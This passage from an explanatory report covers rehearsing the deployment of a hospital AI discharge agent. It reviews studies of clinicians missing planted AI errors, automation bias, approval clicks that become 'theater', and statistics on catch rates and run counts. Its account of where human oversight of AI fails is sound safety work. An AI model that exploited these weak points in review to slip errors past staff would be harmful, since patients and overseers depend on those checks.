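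It is better to record both how long the error lasted and how long the person who caught it took to notice it after opening the list. Suppose the operator releases the list at 2:12, and the doctor opens it at 2:16 and signs it a minute later. The pharmacist opens it at 2:31 and rings the ward at 2:34, and the doctor restores the drug at 2:38. The error lasted 26 minutes, but the list spent 14 of them in the pharmacist's queue, and she noticed the error within three minutes of opening it. A hospital that recorded only the total might retrain her when the problem was her workload.

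In this example, the session tested the pharmacist only because the doctor missed the error. In some sessions, a doctor on the simulation team could sign the wrong list to make sure it reaches the pharmacy. This is another deception and needs the same independent review as the others.

The agent's log records what the agent read, when it produced the list and how it responded to a challenge. The log is weaker evidence that an action took place, so the team should take the times of actions from the hospital's record system where possible. All the clocks also have to agree. The team can check this using the halt test before the session, which every log should record at the same time.

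Observers may mistake activity for care, since a pharmacist who seems to be doing nothing may be comparing two lists. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with basic or better Python skills oversaw a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, in which the code passed the visible checks but broke one of the written requirements. When participants fixed a silent fault, they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task and went without typing for 62% of that time, compared with 5.8 minutes and about 43% when they missed it.

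Participants' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they had caught a fault. In 79% of the cases where they missed a silent fault, they still rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. A hospital therefore can't replace the observers with a questionnaire about how carefully staff think they checked.

A catch rate also needs a comparison without the agent, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant suggesting diagnoses and some without. When the assistant's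 main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. The study was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

The assistant also helped doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. A hospital could make a similar comparison by rehearsing a few discharges without the agent and counting how often ward staff leave out a drug.

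### The Imperial College experiment

The Imperial College London experiment with invented AI recommendations is the closest to a rehearsal. Festor and colleagues had each of the 38 intensive care doctors see six simulated patients with sepsis, making 228 trials in total. In each trial, the doctor examined a manikin, read the chart and could question a researcher playing a nurse. The doctor then chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, and said whether they would welcome a senior colleague's opinion.

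The AI's doses appeared only after that. The doctor said how far they seemed right, chose doses again, and finally said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically. The AI's doses were safe in 152 trials and unsafe in the other 76. One example of an unsafe dose was a dramatic increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so about 13 of the 76 would have gone ahead. The abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations, but that figure also counts trials in which the doctor let the recommendation stand and asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues argue that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected it, but the experiment did not include a senior review.

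The doctors also wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any AI advice, and in 36% after seeing safe advice. Some of the requests that raise the figure from 83% to 92% may therefore have had little to do with the unsafe dose. In a rehearsal, observers should find out whether anyone answered each request for help and what that person decided.

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of the 152. Some of these may have been reasonable disagreements, since the doctors' own doses varied widely even when they had identical information. But that false alarm rate would be a serious problem on a ward. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and about six in ten of those the doctors stopped were unsafe. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe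 one. Staff would probably soon start letting more recommendations through, including more of the unsafe ones.

Half of the doctors had usable eye-tracking data. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but no more often at its explanations, the chart or the monitor. An observer in a pharmacy could similarly note whether the pharmacist opens the old medication list or only rereads the new one.

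Colleagues also had some influence. In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, first decided to stop an unsafe recommendation but then accepted it.

Several features of the experiment probably raised the 83%. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made doctors more likely to stop them. Nobody was under time pressure, and the researchers asked for a verdict on every recommendation. The doctors had also worked out their own doses before seeing the AI's, whereas someone checking an agent's finished list on a ward may never form an independent view. On the other hand, the doctors may have stopped fewer unsafe doses because they were judging numbers they don't normally prescribe. Intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood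 pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose.

The sample also carries less information than 228 independent trials would. Each doctor judged two unsafe recommendations, and someone who missed one may have been more likely to miss the other. The published confidence interval for the 83%, from 75% to 91%, treats every trial as independent, so it is probably too narrow. All the doctors were volunteers in a single simulation suite.

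Doctors appear to do much worse at catching AI errors when nobody asks them to judge the AI's output. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages that came with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors (65% to 75%) did not correct the errors adequately, compared with a miss rate of 17% at Imperial College. The comparison is rough because the errors were of a different kind and may have been harder to see. But editing a draft and sending it is much closer to what staff would do with an agent that writes to patients.

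### Tests of AI documentation

Researchers have also used simulation to test AI tools that write clinical notes, mainly to teach staff or improve the tools. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (Jalilian, Barra and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that listens while an operating team hands a patient over to intensive care. The assistant writes a note organised by the hospital's checklist and flags any item on it that nobody mentioned.

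Two educators first read five scripted handovers aloud and checked the notes the AI assistant wrote. They found 18 errors, an average of 3.6 per note. Seven were wrong entries, such as ephedrine where the speaker had said phenylephrine. Five were omissions, three were items in the wrong place, and three were additions. One addition was an estimate of 50 millilitres for blood loss that the speaker had described only as "minimal". The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that Google has since superseded, so the error rate is a poor guide to current products.

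The researchers then held ten one-hour sessions away from the wards, each with two medical students or first-year residents. Each pair did one handover with a paper checklist and one with the assistant. The trainees rated their ability to tell accurate from inaccurate text at 3.8 out of 5 on average, but the study did not measure how many errors they caught. Because the programmers were confident even when they missed faults, the trainees' ratings are weak evidence that they could spot errors. But several trainees said that seeing the mistakes taught them to check, which is a good reason to let staff see an agent fail before launch.

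Clinicians at Grampians Health, a regional service in Victoria, Australia, used simulation to test an AI transcription tool. University of Melbourne's *Evaluation of AI-enabled transcription for hospital use through simulation testing* reports that this led to 11 changes to the tool and two to the workflow. It doesn't list the changes or give an error rate, so it shows that the sessions helped the developers but not how safe the tool became. Clinicians then used the tool for 12 weeks, dictating their notes straight after seeing patients and never during the consultation, according to University of Melbourne's *Note-taking AI trial underway to free-up time for clinicians in regional hospitals*. A hospital could introduce an agent in a similar way, testing it in simulation before putting it into limited use.

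No published study appears to have tested an AI tool or agent through in situ simulation. The only simulation study in Saleem and colleagues' review of emergency medicine used written cases with 14 doctors at two Japanese hospitals, who still raised concerns about alert fatigue and disruption to their work. Kang and colleagues came closer to in situ simulation because they could take their laptops and tablets onto a ward, but their nurses used a mock-up of the record system and had only simulated patients to think about.

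### Why a rehearsal may overstate the catch rate

Staff in a rehearsal know someone may be watching. The UCLA trainees said they spoke more formally and thought harder about their words because the assistant was recording them. A pharmacist with an observer beside her will probably check more carefully too. The hospital can reduce this effect by relying on the record system's logs and by having observers also attend on ordinary days, so that staff react less to their presence.

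The frequency of errors is harder to correct for. A series of rehearsals might include an error in every session, while the agent in daily use might make one serious error in every 500 discharges. Months of correct work encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people doing the task by hand.

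Automation bias can develop quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Training may not prevent this. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors still reasoned significantly worse.

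However, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* found that cardiologists overseeing a medical AI model usually identified its invented findings. Many of these were mild, and the model corrected itself when a cardiologist questioned it.

The best evidence on rare errors comes from radiologists who did not know which cases were tests. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a Boston hospital's screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists had consented to the study, but none reported recognising a test case. With the test cases included, about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the cancers in the test set. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was an experiment, and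 missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

The study can't separate the effect of cancer's rarity from the effect of being in an experiment, because the two conditions differed in both. A rehearsal also differs from daily work in both ways, so the combined effect is the relevant one here. If that effect were equally large for an agent's errors, a ward that missed 12% of them in rehearsals would miss 30% in ordinary use. Nobody knows whether it is, because searching an image for a tumour is a different task from checking a medication list.

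A recent failure can also sharpen people's attention for a short time. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some faults were obvious because the agent's code failed a visible check. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task right after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Organisers who inject two errors in quick succession may be measuring how alert staff are just after the first.

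Staff also learn between sessions. In the same study, participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. This improvement is useful if the rehearsals are meant as training, but it makes later results from the same people a weaker guide to how colleagues who have never taken part would perform. Repeating one kind of failure may also teach people to catch only that kind, a risk that *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* raises about experiments with drivers.

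Copying the Boston design, by inserting one wrong list among hundreds of real ones, might suit an agent that only summarises records. In Boston, the hospital blocked the test mammograms from official reports, and radiologists learned that a case was a test when they tried to file an abnormal result. If the agent places orders, however, a test order needs a warning that other departments can see, which would reveal the test. For that kind of agent, a hospital can spread the sessions over several months, surround each error with correct work, and treat the catch rate as probably too high.

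A failure may be harder to catch in a rehearsal than in real work because the test patient arrived that afternoon and nobody on the ward knows her. A nurse who has looked after a real patient for five days may know that she takes a blood thinner, and so may the patient's daughter. The actor should therefore know the test patient's medicines as well as a real patient would know her own, and mention them if anyone asks.

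### How many runs a hospital needs

A problem that occurs only some of the time may not appear in a short series of rehearsals. If it has a probability *p* of appearing in any one run, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a problem that appears in one run in ten, 28 runs give a 94.8% chance of seeing it and 29 runs give 95.3%.

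| How often the problem appears | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| Half of runs | 5 |
| One run in four | 11 |
| One run in ten | 29 |
| One run in 20 | 59 |
| One run in 100 | 299 |

Even 29 runs are a lot for a ward. At the cancellation rates other programmes have reported, the ward would have to schedule 36 to 53 sessions to complete them.

The same formula shows that a perfect record proves little. Suppose staff catch the missing blood thinner in all 30 runs. If their true miss rate were 9.5%, they would still have a 5% chance of doing this, because 0.905 to the 30th power is about 0.05. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 10%. When staff miss nothing, dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

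When staff miss some of the errors, a small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If they catch the error in 8 of 10 runs, the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97%. With 24 catches in 30 runs, the interval is 61% to 92%. A hospital would need about 200 runs with each of the old and new screens to have a good chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 80% to 90%.

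All of this assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on one ward rarely are. If ten pharmacists each take part three times, and each tends to behave consistently, the 30 runs may provide only as much information as about 15 independent ones. Even if staff caught the failure in all 30, the true miss rate could then be as high as about 18%. If a pharmacist tells her colleagues about the missing blood thinner, the effective number of runs falls further. The hospital should spread the runs across people and shifts, and report the number of people who took part as well as the number of runs.

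Results from different failures can't be combined into one meaningful catch rate. In the programming study, the share of participants who fixed a silent fault ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If organisers do ten runs each with a missing drug, an old kidney result and a false booking, they have three small experiments, and the average catch rate would depend mostly on which errors they chose.

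A hospital that needs more runs can do them in the test copy of its record system, where a pharmacist might review ten lists in half an hour. Those runs are less realistic but good enough for comparing two versions of a screen. Sessions on the ward are better for finding latent safety threats, some of which will show up in a single session held under the right conditions. For example, one Saturday session should reveal an inbox that nobody watches at weekends.

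Misses are also more informative than catches when there are only a few runs. If staff fail to notice the omitted blood thinner in three of five independent runs, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at least 19%. Because the omission could cause a stroke, that is enough to justify a change without a sixth run.

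## Fixing what was found and deciding whether to deploy

Hospitals are much better at finding latent safety threats than at resolving them. Weller and colleagues followed up 278 threats that staff had recorded during 20 NetworkZ courses at 15 New Zealand hospitals. Three months after each course, local convenors reported that their hospitals had resolved 78 (28%). The hospitals had resolved 48% of the equipment threats and 42% of those in the physical environment, but only 12% of those involving teamwork.

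The odds that a hospital would resolve a threat fell by about 20% with each additional 100 beds, although the confidence interval nearly included no effect. Hospitals resolved the most dangerous threats only slightly more often than moderate ones. Of the 19 threats the researchers rated as extreme risks, 13 (68%) were still open after three months, compared with 74% of the moderate ones. But the hospitals never saw these ratings, so they couldn't have used them to set priorities.

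The true rate may be lower than 28%, because convenors who had fixed nothing had less reason to answer the follow-up. Convenors had originally reported 885 threats from 67 courses, and the 78 confirmed fixes are about 9% of that total. But some hospitals may have fixed threats without reporting it, and three months is a short time to rebuild a room or rewrite a policy. Nobody independently checked the fixes. Weller and colleagues put the rate at around 45% for a children's resuscitation service in Queensland, described in *Outreach simulation for system improvement* (St-Onge-St-Hilaire, Lawton and colleagues, 2025), but the two studies used different methods.

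### Why threats stay open

Weller and colleagues also interviewed 15 convenors, who said they fixed what they could themselves. One hospital quickly sorted out its confusing oxygen connectors. Problems that involved another department tended to stall. A nurse who wrote to the head of radiology about lead aprons got no reply. An emergency physician said that communication with the blood bank had come up as a problem every time, and that the possible solutions all seemed too hard. Another said that nobody was responsible for acting on the list of threats, so some of them got lost.

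Some convenors entered threats in their hospital's incident reporting system, but committees did not necessarily prioritize them unless someone had already been harmed. Seniority helped at one hospital, where the convenor was the chief medical officer and could take problems straight to the board. In Queensland, several regional educators said a written report from the visiting simulation service gave them the outside authority to press for action on a neglected problem.

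These are mostly the views of clinicians who wanted changes. Department heads might describe the same disputes as disagreements about what was worth fixing.

Threats around AI agents will probably be harder to fix than most equipment threats. Suppose a rehearsal shows that pharmacists miss an omitted blood thinner because their screen displays only the new medication list. The vendor of the record system controls the screen, the hospital's informatics team may control the agent's instructions, and the pharmacy decides who reviews the list. This is more like the blood bank problem than the oxygen connector problem. Ngo and colleagues warn that vendor-controlled agents may be slow to adapt to local needs.

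A hospital that configures its own agent can sometimes act faster, as ECU Health did when it adjusted the prompts that produced overlong discharge summaries. Before the first session, the organisers should find out who can change each part of the system and how long a change takes. They also need a senior sponsor because, as Lounsbury and colleagues point out, simulation teams often belong to a hospital's education department rather than its safety department.

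### Following a threat until someone has retested the fix

The Society for Simulation in Healthcare's *Latent Safety Threat Workgroup Position Statement* (Washock, Nimmo and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on detecting, reporting, following up and retesting threats. It sets out three tiers, from what any hospital can do at little cost to what a well-resourced one should aim for. The society's announcement, *SSH LST Workgroup Position Statement* (2025), is dated February 2025. That is almost certainly a mistake for February 2026, since the statement cites an article from a July–August 2025 journal issue.

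One of the examples in the companion document concerns defibrillator pads that are missing from an emergency cart:

| Tier | What happens after the session |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundational readiness | The facilitator tells the charge nurse, who replaces the pads. Nobody tracks the problem or sets a deadline |
| 2. Operational integration | The facilitator logs the problem and emails the unit's leaders and the quality team. The unit manager restocks the pads and adds them to the daily cart check, and staff hear about the fix |
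| 3. Strategic embedding | The problem enters the hospital's safety event system with a risk rating, a responsible person and a due date. A committee monitors it, and the hospital changes its cart policy and audits every unit |

Washock and colleagues distinguish mitigation, which is any action that reduces a risk, from resolution, which requires someone to verify that the threat is gone and has not returned. A vendor's promise to correct an agent in its next release is neither mitigation nor resolution. At the top tier, hospitals routinely use simulation to check their fixes. For example, if a session revealed a dead battery in a video laryngoscope, later sessions would test how staff charge the device and what they do when it fails.

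The tiers reflect expert consensus, and there is no evidence yet that hospitals on the third tier resolve more threats than those on the first. The document also says its tiers are not prescriptive. The first tier still looks inadequate for an agent with write access, because it lets a hospital go live without knowing whether anyone has fixed the problem.

Retests need careful design to show whether a fix worked. In *Simulation-Based System Analysis*, a children's hospital rehearsed connecting COVID-19 patients to a heart-lung support machine. It ran the same scenario three times, changing the procedure after each session based on what the participants and seven observers noticed. The surgical team or the unit also changed between sessions, which helps to find new problems but makes it hard to judge the fixes. To test a fix for the missing blood thinner, a hospital should repeat the same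 omission with pharmacists who haven't seen it before.

### Sorting findings by remedy

Organisers can sort what they find by what would have to change. These examples use the invented discharge agent:

| What the rehearsal showed | What to change | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drops drugs that the ward had only paused | The agent | Correct its instructions, and have ordinary software compare the old and new lists |
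| It messages a relative whom the patient never named | Its permissions | Block messages to anyone the patient hasn't approved |
| The pharmacist can't see which drugs have gone | The screen | Show both lists side by side and mark the differences |
| Its requests for help go unread at weekends | The workflow or staffing | Send them to the on-call pharmacist, or switch the agent off at weekends |
| Staff repeatedly miss a potentially fatal error, and nobody can prevent it | The decision to deploy | Keep the agent off the ward |

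Many findings have more than one possible remedy, and the best ones, such as a block on messages to unapproved numbers, usually work even when everyone is busy. Ngo and colleagues argue that such limits turn part of the safety problem from one of unpredictable model behaviour into one of access control and validation, which software engineers already know how to manage. But a software rule covers only the cases its developers thought of. For example, a comparison of two drug lists will flag a drug missing from one, but not a drug that appears on both and should have been stopped.

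When a rehearsal goes badly, the easiest response is to add a human check, which needs no vendor or new software and can start the next morning. But this check is often weak, because the new checker may have no more time or information than the people who missed the error. Ngo and colleagues call an approval click "theater" when the reviewer can't easily inspect the proposal or lacks the time or authority to challenge it. They recommend showing reviewers everything they need on the screen and making refusal the default for consequential decisions.

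They also recommend monitoring how often people approve the agent's proposals, and suggest that a step with a very high approval rate might be automated further. That could be dangerous, because a pharmacist who approves 99.9% of lists may be working with an excellent agent or may have stopped reading them. To find out which, the hospital needs someone else to review a sample of the lists she approved.

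A human check is most useful when the checker knows something the agent doesn't. For example, a nurse can ask the patient which tablets they take at home, while a second pharmacist looking at the same screen has no new source of information.

### Estimating how many errors will reach patients

A hospital can estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the number of discharges, the agent's error rate and the share of errors that staff miss. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 discharges a year, and its agent made 2 errors per 1,000 discharges in a silent trial. That would mean 40 errors a year. If staff caught 83% of them, the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped in the Imperial College experiment, the number left would be:

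20,000 × 0.002 × (1 − 0.83) = 6.8

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | Top of the Imperial College confidence interval | 4 |
| 83% | Imperial College result | 7 |
| 75% | Bottom of that interval | 10 |
| 30% | Roughly what primary care doctors managed when editing AI-drafted messages | 28 |

The catch rate is the least reliable input. The range from 75% to 91% does not account for the differences between intensive care doctors in a simulation suite and pharmacists on a busy afternoon. The last row also comes from a different task, but it shows how much the answer depends on which experiment the ward resembles. If a hospital has a catch rate from its own rehearsals, it should use that, bearing in mind that it is probably too high.

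The error rate is uncertain as well, which leaves the number of discharges as the only reliable figure. If the silent trial covered 3,000 discharges and reviewers found six errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7 to 4.4 per 1,000. With an 83% catch rate, that gives between 2 and 15 uncaught errors a year. Blocking the agent's actions may also have distorted the error count, and reviewers may have overlooked some omissions.

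A total also doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose that 30 of the 40 errors are wrong appointment times and staff catch 90% of them, while the other ten are missing blood thinners and staff catch 60%. About seven errors still reach patients, but four of them could cause a stroke. The hospital should do the calculation separately for each serious kind of error.

These figures mean little without the number of errors that reach patients when staff prepare discharges by hand. An agent that leaves serious mistakes in seven lists a year would be a clear improvement if 30 such lists now reach patients, but it would make care worse if only three do. The hospital can estimate the current number by reviewing past discharges, using the same definition of an error. But if serious mistakes are as rare as 7 in 20,000, a review of 3,000 records would be expected to find only about one.

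The calculation also treats errors as if they occur one at a time. A tired doctor's mistake usually affects one patient, but a faulty update could make an agent repeat the same omission on every ward until someone notices. The agent could therefore make many errors in a single week even if its average error rate for the year is low.

The hospital can use the same arithmetic to estimate what an extra check would achieve. A second pharmacist who spent two minutes on every list would need about 670 hours a year. If she caught 83% of the errors that everyone else missed, only about one a year would remain. But those errors are probably harder to see, and the first pharmacist may check less carefully once she knows a colleague will look again. If the second pharmacist caught half of them, she would stop between three and four errors a year, at nearly 200 hours of checking per error. That may be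 worthwhile to prevent a stroke, but the hospital should first try showing the two lists side by side.

### Four ways to proceed

The hospital can refuse the agent, restrict what it may do, release it in stages or release it everywhere.

Refusing to deploy an agent is a normal outcome. Bruce (2026) reported in October, in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems still rule out some uses of AI. A hospital should refuse an agent if staff can't reliably halt it, or if they keep missing a potentially fatal error that no available remedy prevents. The refusal can be temporary, with a list of what the vendor would have to change.

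Restricting write access keeps some of the benefit. The discharge agent could summarise charts and prepare lists but leave every booking and message to staff. This works only if staff review the agent's work before approving it, and a rehearsal should already have given some idea of whether they do.

In a staged release, the agent starts with few patients and limited permissions, and gets more of both as evidence accumulates. Ngo and colleagues recommend a pilot before full deployment, with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback. Mass General Brigham, a large Boston health system, monitors how AI tools perform in real use before extending them organisation-wide, according to MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*.

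For the discharge agent, the first stage might be one ward on weekdays, with a pharmacist independently reviewing every list before the patient leaves. Nights and weekends could come next, then permission to book blood tests without approval, and then other wards. It is better to change only one of these at a time so that the hospital can tell what caused a new problem.

Full release straight after rehearsal makes sense only where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. That might be true of an agent that suggests the order in which a case manager reads charts, but not of one that sends medication instructions to patients.

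Each stage needs written conditions for moving back as well as forward. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sepsis model whose predictions become unreliable for patients aged 70 or over. The hospital turns off the alerts for that group only and returns those patients to standard care. Engineers find that a workflow change has altered the timing of the data, recalibrate the model, test it silently for seven days and turn the alerts back on. The article covers risk prediction models, and Fosset and colleagues consider their framework necessary but insufficient for language models. An agent is also harder to pause than an alert, because someone has to take over its work, including any unfinished tasks.

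Monitoring has to cover the staff as well as the software. Fosset and colleagues note that a model can stop helping patients even when its accuracy hasn't dropped, for instance because clinicians have changed how they work and no longer act on its alerts. A hospital that tracked only the discharge agent's error rate wouldn't notice that pharmacists had stopped opening the old medication list.

### The case for releasing sooner and rehearsing less

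A sceptic could argue that a hospital would learn more per hour of staff time from a careful staged release than from rehearsals. A 28-bed ward might discharge 40 patients a week, or 400 over ten weeks of limited use. An independent pharmacist who spent ten minutes reviewing each discharge would need about 67 hours. Ten rehearsals would take considerably more staff time and produce only ten observations, all with an actor and an observer in the room. Real use also includes odd cases that no scenario writer would invent.

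This argument is right for common problems. Fosset and colleagues describe software for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on stored images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out. A few days of limited use or a single rehearsal would reveal problems like these.

The argument is much weaker for rare and serious errors. If the agent leaves out a blood thinner in one discharge in 2,000, there is only an 18% chance that this happens at least once in 400 discharges. After ten weeks without an omission, the hospital would probably still not know whether its pharmacists catch the error, and the pharmacists would have had ten weeks to get used to an agent that seems reliable. A rehearsal can produce the omission on the first afternoon, without putting a patient at risk of a stroke if the pharmacists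 miss it.

The independent reviewer would protect patients during the pilot, but her presence also changes what the hospital is measuring, because the ward's staff know that she will check after they do. When the hospital withdraws her, it still won't know how carefully they check without her.

Hospitals should decide how to test an agent according to the harm it could do. A staged release may be enough for an agent that only summarises records for staff who read the originals anyway. For an agent that places orders or advises patients, hospitals should first rehearse a few of its most dangerous failures, then use a staged release to find problems nobody thought to rehearse.

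### When to rehearse again

Ngo and colleagues say that a hospital should consider revalidating an agent after any change to its model, prompts, task instructions, knowledge sources, interfaces or permissions. Repeating live sessions every time would be impractical. The FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan for machine-learning devices sets out in advance which updates are acceptable. Fosset and colleagues suggest, for example, allowing minor recalibration of a sepsis model during a trial but prohibiting a major change to its architecture.

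A hospital could draw up a similar plan for its rehearsals, based mainly on whether a change affects what staff see, what they have to do, or what the agent can do without them. The triggers below follow from that reasoning, not from any published standard.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model with the same screens and permissions | Desk tests and a short silent trial, then a rehearsal if new kinds of error appear |
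| New prompts or instructions | Desk tests, then a rehearsal if the length, layout or wording of the output changes noticeably |
| A new tool or data source | Desk tests of access and the halt, then a rehearsal if the agent can now affect another department |
| Permission to act without approval | A rehearsal every time |
| A new screen for reviewing the agent's work | Runs in the test copy, then at least one session on the ward |
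| Fewer staff, such as the loss of a weekend pharmacist | A rehearsal, although the software is the same |
| A serious error that staff missed in real use | A rehearsal of that error once the fix is in place |

Much of what a hospital learns from rehearsals remains valid after a model update. For example, if pharmacists couldn't tell from their screen that a drug was missing, updating the model won't fix that. The estimate of remaining risk is less likely to stay valid, because it depends on the model's error rate, which an update can change. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce every model change in advance and let the hospital delay the change until testing is finished.

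### What the sessions cost

Published costs of simulation training vary mainly because some include the revenue a hospital loses while staff train. Verhoeff, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *The surprising costs of on-site surgical team CRM training*, analysed half-day team training sessions in operating theatres at a Dutch university hospital. Each session had five participants and two simulations, and cost between €11,743 and €15,743 at 2024 prices. That included €8,000 to €12,000 in lost revenue from operations the team could not perform, without which a session cost €3,743. The article also cites a two-hour trauma simulation in a Finnish emergency department that cost €1,220 per team, excluding lost revenue.

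A discharge rehearsal doesn't close an operating theatre, so staff time is a better guide to its cost. *Digital simulation in postgraduate maternal medicine education* reports that a face-to-face session in a British simulation room costs £2,702, 85% of it for staffing. In *Implementation of a multi-site neonatal simulation improvement program*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that four Californian neonatal units each spent between 233 and 534.5 person-hours on an in situ simulation programme lasting about a year, including training their own instructors. The organisation that designed and supported the programme spent another 3,456 hours across all the participating hospitals.

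Patient load, rather than money, can sometimes limit how many sessions a unit runs. *A Neonatal Intensive Care Unit's Experience with Implementing an In-Situ Simulation* (Eckels, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the same programme that planned 24 sessions in 2019 but ran 15, mainly because it had too many patients to spare the staff.

The discharge rehearsal described earlier needs three ward staff, five organisers and an actor for a little over an hour and a half, or about 14 person-hours. Preparing the test records, checking the logs and looking again the next morning might add 11 more. Ten sessions would take about 250 person-hours, which is near the bottom of the Californian range and well under half of the 670 hours a year that a second pharmacist would spend checking every list. Fixing the problems found will take more time, and the hospital should set that time aside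 before the first session.
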